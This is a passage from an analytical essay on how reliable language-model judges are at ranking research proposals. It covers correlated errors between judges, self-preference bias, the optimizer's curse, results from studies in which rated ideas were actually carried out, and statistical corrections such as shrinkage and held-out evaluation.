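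Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same error. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of their recorded errors and could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Unlike mistakes in the key, this is a real source of shared error, and it could affect judges of research too.

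A third dataset comes from a task closer to scoring proposals. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. With that correlation, averaging ten judges would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones.

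The true correlation is probably lower than the measured one, because any mistake in the human rating enters both models' measured errors and makes them look more alike. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.65. At a true correlation of 0.30, ten judges would be as informative as 2.7 independent ones.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) avoids part of this problem because three people rated each item separately. It compares five model judges with the human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

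| What the raters scored | Correlation between two models | Correlation between two people | Correlation between a model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented information) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality, with checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed less with people. These figures are correlations between scores, but we can use them to estimate the correlation between the models' errors if we treat what the human raters have in common as the true value. For linguistic acceptability, two people's scores correlate at 0.357, so one person's scores correlate with the true value at the square root of 0.357, or about 0.60. A model's scores correlate with a person's at 0.207, so they correlate with the true value at 0.207 divided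 by 0.60, or about 0.35. True value therefore accounts for about 12% of the variance in a model's scores. If the models' errors were independent, their scores would correlate at only about 0.12, but they correlate at 0.356. Dividing the excess by the 88% of the variance that is error gives an error correlation of about 0.27.

The same calculation gives an error correlation of about 0.23 for hallucinations and 0.26 for task quality. Ten judges with errors correlated at 0.25 would be about as informative as three independent ones, and a panel of any size would be no more informative than four. The models tracked human ratings of task quality better because their errors were smaller, not less correlated.

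Anything real that the models noticed but the people missed counts as error in this estimate, and any mistakes that people and models share count as true value. Still, the estimate is close to the adjusted figure for résumés, which makes a correlation of around 0.3 seem more plausible than 0.65. None of these judges rated research proposals, where the correlation could be quite different.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them randomly. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates, so part of the models' agreement was legitimate. Still, the result suggests that a proposal undervalued by one model will often do badly with others.

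### Judges that overrate work like their own

To test the link between generator and judge, Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company on the Helm leaderboard as a judge, and marked other models' answers correct if they matched the judge's. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked correct when the judge had made the same mistake. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers wrong.

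Suppose a judge and a weaker model both miss the same 20% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge gives the weaker model 12 percentage points of undeserved credit. If each chooses at random among three wrong answers, the undeserved credit is 6.7 points. Something similar could happen with research proposals if the generator and the judge both rated an ineffective method as effective. The generator would propose projects that depended on the method, and the judge would approve them.

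Kim and colleagues describe work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. They examined how this similarity affects model judges, which may favor models like themselves, and how it affects the training of stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Both matter for oversight because a supervising model is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the model it supervises.

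*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about research. In the study, 26 models proposed hypotheses based on the research puzzle and background from scientists' preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists rated hypotheses written for their own papers, and 5,259 of them gave usable ratings.

Model judges also rated the generated hypotheses and the scientists' original ones on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 gave the generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the generated hypotheses 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36. With gaps of this size, generated hypotheses would take most of the top places in a mixed pool ranked by novelty.

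These gaps may not be entirely error. Bao and colleagues say that no expert evidence in their study supports the gaps, but the scientists rated only generated hypotheses, so their ratings could neither confirm nor contradict the gaps. In the Stanford study, human experts also rated model-written ideas as more novel, by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. The setup of the Bao study may also have favored the generated hypotheses. The background for each puzzle came from a paper written to motivate its own hypothesis, which may have made that hypothesis look like the obvious next step.

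The judges' ratings also correlated weakly with the scientists' ratings, at no more than 0.35 for any judge on any dimension. The judges placed most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. When Bao and colleagues instead asked the judges which of two hypotheses was more novel, the judges agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time. Rewording the question without altering its meaning also changed the judges' preferences.

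The generators also rarely predicted that an effect would be absent. Such hypotheses appeared in 0.8% of the papers, but every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper contained one, none of the models proposed one. A judge can't choose a hypothesis that isn't in the pool, and adding another model as a generator would rarely have supplied it.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own work

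A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote which answer.

Models that gave more accurate answers were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. The more accurate models also preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that when one answer in a pair was correct and the other incorrect, and the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own, it was right about 97% of the time. On the other tasks, the figures for the strongest models were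 between 81% and 89%.

The same model judged its own mistakes poorly. When its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. This is consistent with the 97% figure, which measures how trustworthy its preferences were overall, because when only one of the two answers was wrong, it was rarely this model's. The 86% figure matters more when a laboratory chooses the top candidate from a large pool, since that choice favors candidates with large errors.

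Having the judge reason at length before answering reduced this bias. But we can't assume the 97% figure carries over to research proposals, because nobody can check a proposal by working out the answer again, as a judge often can with a mathematics problem.

For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a model preferred its own answer with how often a panel of three other models preferred that answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 21.6 percentage points more often than the panel did, but for the larger Llama 3.1 70B the gap was only 0.4 points. That small gap is consistent with the 86% figure, because an average over all answers can hide a strong bias on the few that are wrong.

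Style accounted for part of the difference. In another test, Chen, Wang and colleagues had a separate model rewrite both models' answers in the same style. The smaller model's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the larger model's from 3.3 to 1.4. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 pairs, so it was a reasonable but imperfect standard. It also couldn't reveal a bias that all the models shared, because it would have had the same bias.

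### A preference for model-written text in general

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favor their own writing because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, they tested three models on news summaries, and GPT-4 was much better than the other two at identifying its own summaries. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* points out that the link between recognition and preference was only correlational. A model could favor its own writing without recognizing it if it rates highly the same style it tends to write in.

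In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) collected data that help separate these explanations. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these descriptions and a human-written one. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model favored its own writing over the other models' writing.

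Some models write more attractive text than others, and some choose model-written text more often, whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin removed both effects by arranging the results in a five-by-five grid, with the same five models as writers and judges. The premium for a model's own text is the average of the five cells where a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty.

| Type of text | Model-written text chosen when the judge wrote it | Model-written text chosen when another model wrote it | Own-model premium |
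|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 points |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 points |

Averaged over the three types, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether chance could explain it, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning which judge counted as the author's own model. Seventeen of them gave a premium at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, but it can't rule out a premium of two or three points.

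The models' shared preference for AI-written text was much larger. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' preference was weaker for paper abstracts, the type of text closest to a research proposal.

The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer. However, the data are public, and the rebuilt grids matched every published value.

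Żatuchin's review of other work suggests that premiums vary by model and setting. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang et al., 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favored their own text and nine favored the other. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni et al., 2026) found that judges favored other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output. *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp et al., 2026) found family effects of 6.6 points for GPT models and 11.5 for Gemma models on medical questions. A judge from another family would avoid these effects, but not a preference that all families share.

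### Shared taste and shared beliefs

There is stronger evidence that language models share errors than that a model favors its own writing in particular. This supports two of the three correlations fairly well. A judge's bias toward model-written text affects all model-written proposals, so it mostly cancels when every candidate comes from a model, but it can distort comparisons with human proposals. Errors shared among judges limit the value of a panel, even when its models come from several companies.

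The correlation c between the generator's errors and the judge's is harder to estimate. It could be large for every combination of generator and judge even if there is no own-model premium. If every model has the same preferences, a judge from another company will overrate the drafts the generator prefers about as much as the generator's own model would, so the premium will be close to zero.

The results also depend on whether the texts differ in style or in substance. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the human and model-written descriptions covered the same items, so a judge's beliefs about the facts had little influence. Żatuchin also analyzed an experiment from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which models answered questions using one passage retrieved from a database and one written by a model. The own-model premium in that experiment was about 15 percentage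 points. A model's own passage tended to repeat what the model already believed, and passages by other models in the same family had nearly as large an advantage.

Research proposals contain predictions about which methods will work. If the same model generates and judges them, the generator and judge could share mistaken beliefs as well as a writing style. This is plausible because, in the mathematics results, a strong model usually stood by its own wrong answers. A judge from another model family would probably share fewer of those beliefs, but still many.

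No study discussed here measured c for research proposals. To measure it, a laboratory could keep the drafts that its generators discard and have independent experts score samples of the discarded and submitted drafts. If the judge overrates the submitted drafts more than the discarded ones, its errors probably correlate with the generator's. Separating a model's bias toward its own work from a bias that all models share would require several generators and judges. Żatuchin calculated that adding models would help more than adding trials. Eight models with 200 trials for each combination of writer and judge would detect a five-point premium about as reliably as five models with 3,000.

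## What happened when rated proposals were carried out

Nobody can fully check a proposal's rating without doing the research. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the Stanford study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19.

Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told its source. Random assignment prevented participants from picking the ideas that looked best. They had three months and could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, using a form that closely matched the one used for the original ideas.

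| Average score out of ten | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas before execution | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas after execution | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Change | −1.05 | −1.76 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas before execution | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas after execution | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Change | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.63 |

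The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The fall in effectiveness is the most informative because it is the gap between a prediction and an experimental result. On the reviewers' scale, a 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, a 5 meant mixed results, and a 3 meant results mostly on par with existing methods.

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on average on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the differences are significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse, though it is good evidence that reviewers had overrated them relative to the human ones.

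Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Participants spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. Another 23 people started a project but didn't finish, one because the idea was too vague to carry out and the rest for personal reasons.

### Whether the fall is an optimizer's curse

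The experts' ratings didn't affect which ideas people carried out, so choosing the highest-rated ideas can't explain the fall in scores. If the experts had been unbiased, overrated and underrated ideas would have balanced out in a random sample, and the average score would have stayed about the same.

The 24 AI ideas had an average overall rating of 5.38, compared with 4.85 for the model's top picks in the original study. The difference may be due to chance, or some of the ideas may have come from the list that Si chose by hand. Even if the whole difference was error, it would explain only about half a point of the two-point fall.

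The AI ideas had gone through a different selection earlier, when the model judge's tournament kept about seven of the 200 distinct ideas on each topic. No human idea went through a ranking like that. If the model judge and the human reviewers tend to overrate the same ideas, the tournament would have picked ideas that the reviewers also overrated, much as a generator's private selection does. Another possible explanation, which leads to different predictions, is that reviewers overrate AI ideas in general, whether or not a model has ranked them highly.

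| Ideas carried out | If the tournament inflated the ratings | If reviewers overrate AI ideas in general |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas ranked lowest in the tournament | Scores rise relative to human ideas | Scores fall about as far as those of the top AI ideas |
| AI ideas drawn at random from the 200 | Scores fall no further than those of human ideas | Scores fall about as far as those of the top AI ideas |
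| Human ideas that won a similar tournament | Scores fall | Scores hold up as well as those of other human ideas |

The study can't test these predictions, because its AI ideas had all been selected and its human ideas had not. But we can estimate how strongly the model judge's errors would have to correlate with the reviewers' errors for the tournament to explain the whole difference. Suppose the judge's scores had a reliability of 0.5 and the reviewers' errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The top seven of 200 ideas would score about 2.2 standard deviations above the judge's average. If the correlation between the errors is c, the reviewers would overrate those seven by an average of 2.2 × 1.5 × √0.5 × c, or about 2.3c points.

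The AI ideas' overall scores fell by 1.35 points more than the human ideas' scores. For selection by the tournament to explain this whole difference, the judge's errors would need a correlation of about 0.58 with the human raters' errors. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.83 points more, which would require a correlation of about 0.78. Even if the judge's scores were pure error, the required correlations would be 0.41 and 0.55. The earlier evidence suggested a correlation of around 0.3 between two language models, and the correlation between a model and a person is probably lower. Selection may have contributed, but a general tendency to overrate AI ideas probably explains more of the fall.

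### What the reviewers missed

The reviewers didn't know which ideas were AI-generated, so something in the proposals must have misled them. Overambitious experiments may be one reason. In six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, participants replaced the proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One reviewer had praised a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and another later criticized the finished project for lacking human evaluation. But without those six ideas, the AI ideas' overall scores would still have fallen by an average of 2.01 points.

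The written reviews suggest a more general reason. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that if the experiments succeeded, an idea would make "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference", but admitted that the method might well fail. After execution, almost all reviewers considered the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing requirements, which earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned.

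Reviewers who assume that a proposal's method will work overrate the proposal more when the method is less likely to work. Suppose a project is worth 7 if its method works and 3 if it doesn't. If the chance of success is 90%, its expected value is 6.6, so a score of 7 is only slightly too high. If the chance is 50%, its expected value is 5, and the same score is two points too high. Experienced researchers may be better than AI models at judging which methods will work. If so, assuming success would inflate the scores of AI ideas more, even if reviewers didn't prefer how models write. The study didn't test this explanation.

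### What selecting by these ratings would have done

The study also shows how well the first ratings predicted the later ones. The table gives the correlation between each idea's average scores before and after execution.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

All of these correlations are close enough to zero to be due to chance. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for their overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.32. The tournament probably also left the AI ideas closer together in quality, which would weaken the correlation.

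If scores vary by about the same amount before and after execution, the correlation is also the share of an idea's lead that survives. The AI idea with the highest overall rating would then have kept at most about a third of its lead over the other AI ideas, and perhaps none. A laboratory that had carried out only the top-rated ideas from the combined pool would therefore have been disappointed for two reasons. It would have chosen mostly AI ideas, which reviewers overrated as a group, and among those it would have tended to choose ideas rated too high by chance. The study avoided the second problem by assigning ideas at random.

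### Carrying out every proposal

A laboratory that carries out only its top-ranked proposal never learns whether another would have been better. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this by attempting every proposal. Six models each read seven recent papers on language models and related topics. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments working alone and five more working as a team of several copies. One run failed, which left 83 sets of five proposals, or 415 experiments.

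Each proposal named a statistic and a threshold that the statistic should pass. Before any experiment ran, the proposing agent estimated the probability of passing and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then implemented the experiments, with up to 45 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. Three models, acting as auditors, judged whether each experiment was valid, rated its research value from 0 to 3 and ranked the five in each set.

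The agent's first choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. If the values are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the agent's and the auditors' rankings. But the experiment the agent wrote down first did about as well, and the agent's first choice beat it by three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of the sets.

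Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first. In 61% of the sets, the first experiment also appeared on lists of follow-up experiments that models drew up from the paper alone, compared with 35% for the fifth. Ranking therefore seems to have added little to whatever judgment the order of writing already reflected.

The auditors' preferences are a weak standard because the auditors may share the agents' biases. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. Both the auditors and the agents favored obvious follow-ups and experiments that passed their thresholds or seemed likely to, so some of the 38% could reflect a shared preference for safe experiments. The auditors had also seen the results, while the agents had not. Kanke tested the auditors by planting a defect in copies of ten experiments, and a majority of the auditors caught eight of the defects without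 flagging any of the originals. This suggests the auditors can find mistakes, but not that they can tell which research is valuable.

The forecasts can be judged more firmly, because a result either passes its threshold or doesn't. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for passing, 0 for failing), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while forecasts based only on how often the other papers' experiments had passed scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well. The agents' advantage over it was 0.006, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.021, so their own reading and literature search made no measurable difference.

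Whether an experiment passed depended partly on how strict its threshold was, so passing doesn't by itself show that the research was good. In one case, four sets tested nearly the same question, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three had set a threshold of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set eight and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests than the two large Claude models. The GPT models' sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the Claude models, but the GPT models proposed most of the experiments that extended the paper in a non-obvious way.

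Four models overestimated how often their experiments would pass, and two underestimated it. Kanke's published data would allow a direct test of the optimizer's curse. One could take the experiment with the highest forecast from each set and compare the average of those forecasts with how often those experiments passed. If the gap is larger than for the other experiments, selection has inflated the forecasts.

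### Choosing between programs and published methods

Models predict results better when the result is a score on a fixed test and they can see in detail what will be run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, studied an agent that writes programs to solve machine-learning tasks. The agent can write many versions of a program, but each takes time to run, so a model first chooses which to run.

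In a test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, three leading models picked the more promising program 65% to 67% of the time. The more promising program was the one that reached the higher score, either itself or through later revisions. The models saw the plans, the code and the scores of earlier programs. Accuracy improved when the judge could also run small pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 65% to 79% with five minutes of experiments and to 84% with four hours.

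Under the normal model, a judge with reliability r picks the truly better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π. Applied to these figures, the formula gives GPT-5 a reliability of about 0.20 from reading alone and 0.61 after five-minute pilots. Both estimates are probably too high, because Foster and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores. If the estimates were right, the pilots would increase the winner's true lead in a pool of 15 from about 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations.

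Screening candidates also improved the finished work. Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and tested it on 20 tasks. Its average score was 0.684 when it picked a candidate at random, 0.711 when a model read the candidates first, and 0.729 with pilot experiments. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748. Reading therefore closed about 40% of the gap between picking at random and running everything, and pilots closed about 70%. The same Qwen model wrote and judged the programs, so a model can be a useful judge of its own candidates. The improvement was only just statistically significant.

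Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested models on a task closer to judging proposals. They collected 11,488 pairs of published methods that researchers had tested on the same benchmark, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked the models which method had scored higher. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model was right 77.1% of the time after training on such pairs.

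Choosing among new proposals is probably harder, because all of these methods had worked well enough for someone to publish them and report a score. The main test set also contained only pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations, so it didn't include methods that performed almost equally well. Training and test methods often came from the same benchmarks, so the tuned model could learn what tends to work on each one. An untuned version of the small model scored well below 50%, which suggests that the scoring penalized invalid or inconsistent answers. If so, these accuracies may not be directly comparable with those in other studies.

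### Predicting the size of an improvement

When a model forecasts how much an idea will help, researchers can measure the overstatement directly. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had three models propose changes to programs for eight data-science competitions and then implement them. Five models predicted the new score from the code, the idea and the exact changes. Excluding failed runs left 269 ideas. The paper measured every score change in standard deviations of the real score changes on the same task.

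They report that all five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. This is compatible with the optimizer's curse because someone choosing an idea has the opposite problem: they know the predicted effect and need to estimate the real one.

Two different slopes relate predicted change and real change. The first is the average predicted change for each unit of real change, and the second is the average real change for each unit of predicted change. Their product is R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line predicts from the other. For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49 and the first slope is 0.61, so the second is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of one standard deviation, the real gain therefore averages about 0.80 standard deviations.

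| Model | R² | Predicted change per unit of real change | Real change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column is below 1 for every model, so the highest predictions tend to be too high, even though the models underestimate large effects. Less cautious predictions would overstate gains more. An unbiased judge with independent errors would have a first slope of 1 and a second slope equal to R², so if it were as accurate as Opus 5.5, only 49% of a gain it predicted would be real. Opus 5.5's predictions were closer to zero than such a judge's would be, which removed much of the overstatement.

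The top pick can still be useful. Bansal and colleagues calculate that under a normal model, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's top pick. These figures may be too high for ordinary use, because the researchers asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, which probably spread the results out and made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. But they ran each idea only once, and random variation in training would have made the predictions look less accurate than they were.

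Models also showed no sign of favoring their own ideas. After adjusting for how optimistic each model was overall, a model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions (interval −0.06 to 0.08). This suggests that own-model bias is small when a judge has to predict a measurable result, but it doesn't rule out errors that all models share.

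Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict results, using 1,173 experiments from four of their machine-learning problems. The models were given the earlier experiments in the same run, with their scores. A simple forecast that repeated the last score had an average error of 0.608, in units of the typical change between experiments. Random variation between identical runs made an average error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models closed half of the gap between these two errors.

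Their problems came with a clear measure of success, which many research projects lack. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0 needed about twice as much computing time to reach a given result. A weaker model had a similar loss in efficiency. With only four problems, neither effect was statistically significant, but both are large enough to matter if real.

### When every idea can be tested

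If testing is fast enough, a laboratory can test every proposal instead of ranking them first. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code and runs the experiments automatically. One of its two tasks was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%.

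Giving the generator the results of earlier experiments, which it could use to decide what to try next, helped more. The search then found a method that reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the second task, training a small language model faster, Si and colleagues compared the search with the same number of independent ideas. The search was clearly ahead from the second batch of 80 onward.

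Execution doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because measured results contain errors too. The 69.4% was the highest of about 500 results, each of which was the highest accuracy reached at any point during training. All of them were measured on the same validation problems, so the winning figure is probably somewhat too high. The result on the second task is more trustworthy because Si and colleagues ran the best recipe again on different hardware. It reached the target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the standard recipe, and a lucky first run couldn't have produced that improvement. The best human solution was still much faster, at 2.1 minutes.

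The model that implements an idea can also affect its score. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% of them produced a valid result, but when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, only 42% did. In the data-science competitions, by contrast, Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. A failed test is therefore better evidence against a precisely specified change than against an open-ended idea.

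Human researchers can guard against lucky results by repeating experiments. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest human experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis to tell a real improvement from a lucky run.

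## Corrections and how they performed when tested

Repeating experiments is a simple defense against the optimizer's curse, and statisticians and decision analysts have proposed several others. Some only improve the estimate of the winner's true value, while others change which candidate a laboratory chooses or whether it chooses any.

| Remedy | Effect on the choice | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
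| Shrinkage toward the pool average | None if all scores are equally reliable and errors are normal | The spreads of true values and of errors |
| Held-out evaluation of the winner | None, unless a poor result makes the laboratory drop the winner | A judge that doesn't repeat the first one's errors |
| Short list judged again | Often selects a different candidate | Independent judges with time for more ratings |
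| Acceptance threshold | Can reject every candidate | Results from past candidates |
| Statistical inference on winners | None | Roughly normal errors of known size |

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which combines each score with what the analyst knew before seeing it. The analyst describes how widely true values vary (the prior distribution) and how far scores tend to fall from true values. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, then gives the average true value of candidates with a given score. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, this correction multiplies each score's lead by the reliability, which is the same shrinkage as before.

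With the right inputs, these estimates have no optimizer's curse because they already allow for the positive errors that high scores tend to contain. The highest estimate is therefore right on average.

Empirical Bayes estimates the inputs from the pool itself. This is possible before any research is done because agreement between independent ratings indicates how reliable they are. Berman and colleagues point out that the method works poorly with few candidates, because the estimated spread of true values is very noisy. It can also undervalue a winner that really is far better than the rest.

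*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that people who know little usually choose a prior that is too broad, which leaves part of the bias in place. In the running example of 100 proposals, the winner leads by 3.55 points in score and 1.77 in true value. An analyst whose prior was too broad, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 for true values, would use a reliability of 0.8 and estimate the true lead at 2.84, which is 1.07 too high. An analyst whose prior was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would estimate it at 0.71, which is 1.06 too low.

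Shrinking every lead by the same fraction also assumes normal errors. In the earlier example of rare mistakes, one proposal in 1,000 had an error spread of 20 points instead of one. A Bayesian calculation that included those mistakes would give an estimated lead of about 2.4 points to a proposal that scored 5 points above average, but less than 0.1 to one that scored 30 points above average, because only a badly misjudged proposal could score that high. It would therefore not choose the top-scoring proposal. A calculation that assumed normal errors with the same overall variance would choose the top scorer and give it an estimated lead of about 12.5 points.

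Shrinkage can't correct a pool average that is too high. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, for example, shrinking the AI ideas' overall ratings toward their average would have brought the ratings closer together but left that average about two points above the average after execution.

### A fresh evaluation of the winner

A held-out evaluation needs no prior, and if its errors are unrelated to those in the original score, it is right on average.

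A fresh rating is also noisy. In the running example, its typical error is one point, compared with 0.71 for the correctly shrunk original score. Combining the two reduces the typical error to 0.58, so a laboratory that trusts its prior should use a fresh rating to refine the shrunk estimate rather than replace it.

A laboratory that can't get more ratings can use some of the existing ones to choose the winner and the rest to estimate its value. This removes the bias but leaves fewer ratings for making the choice. Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the two sets swapped and averages the results.

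Berman and colleagues tested these methods and several others on simulated A/B tests with two versions and between 20 and 100 customers, running each setting 20,000 times. To estimate the chosen version's true value with little bias, they recommend cross-fitting when the versions are equally good or moderately different. When the versions differ by 0.8 standard deviations of customers' outcomes, they recommend the uncorrected average, because the better version then usually wins.

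The uncorrected averages of all available ratings are still the best basis for the choice itself, so it makes sense to choose a proposal first and correct its estimated value afterwards. But a correction can make the estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that a company may then be unable to tell when a new version is worth the cost of switching.

A fresh evaluation also fails if it repeats the first one's errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) surveyed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*. Each paper fitted a statistical model to past data, used it to find better decisions, such as prices or medical treatments, and estimated the improvement. In 53 of them, the estimate came from a model instead of observed outcomes, and 35 used the same model they had used to find the decisions.

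Four of the papers split their data, fitting one model to choose the decisions and another to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues show that this doesn't solve the problem, because two models of the same form can have the same systematic errors even if they learn from different data. Modelers also simplify their models to avoid fitting noise, which introduces errors that may be small and harmless for typical past decisions but large for the unusual ones an optimizer picks. A model that is accurate on past data can therefore still give an inaccurate estimate of the improvement.

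To measure how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment method could produce more employment than random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programs had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the research teams began estimating the gains without relying on a model, and its preliminary results looked promising.

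The survey concerned statistical models, not language models that score proposals, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose half the variance of a judge's errors comes from biases that recur whenever it rereads a proposal. If it scores the winner of the running example again, the new score will still be 0.89 points too high on average, half the original overstatement. A different judge whose errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.3 would score the winner about 0.53 points too high.

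### How to divide a fixed number of ratings

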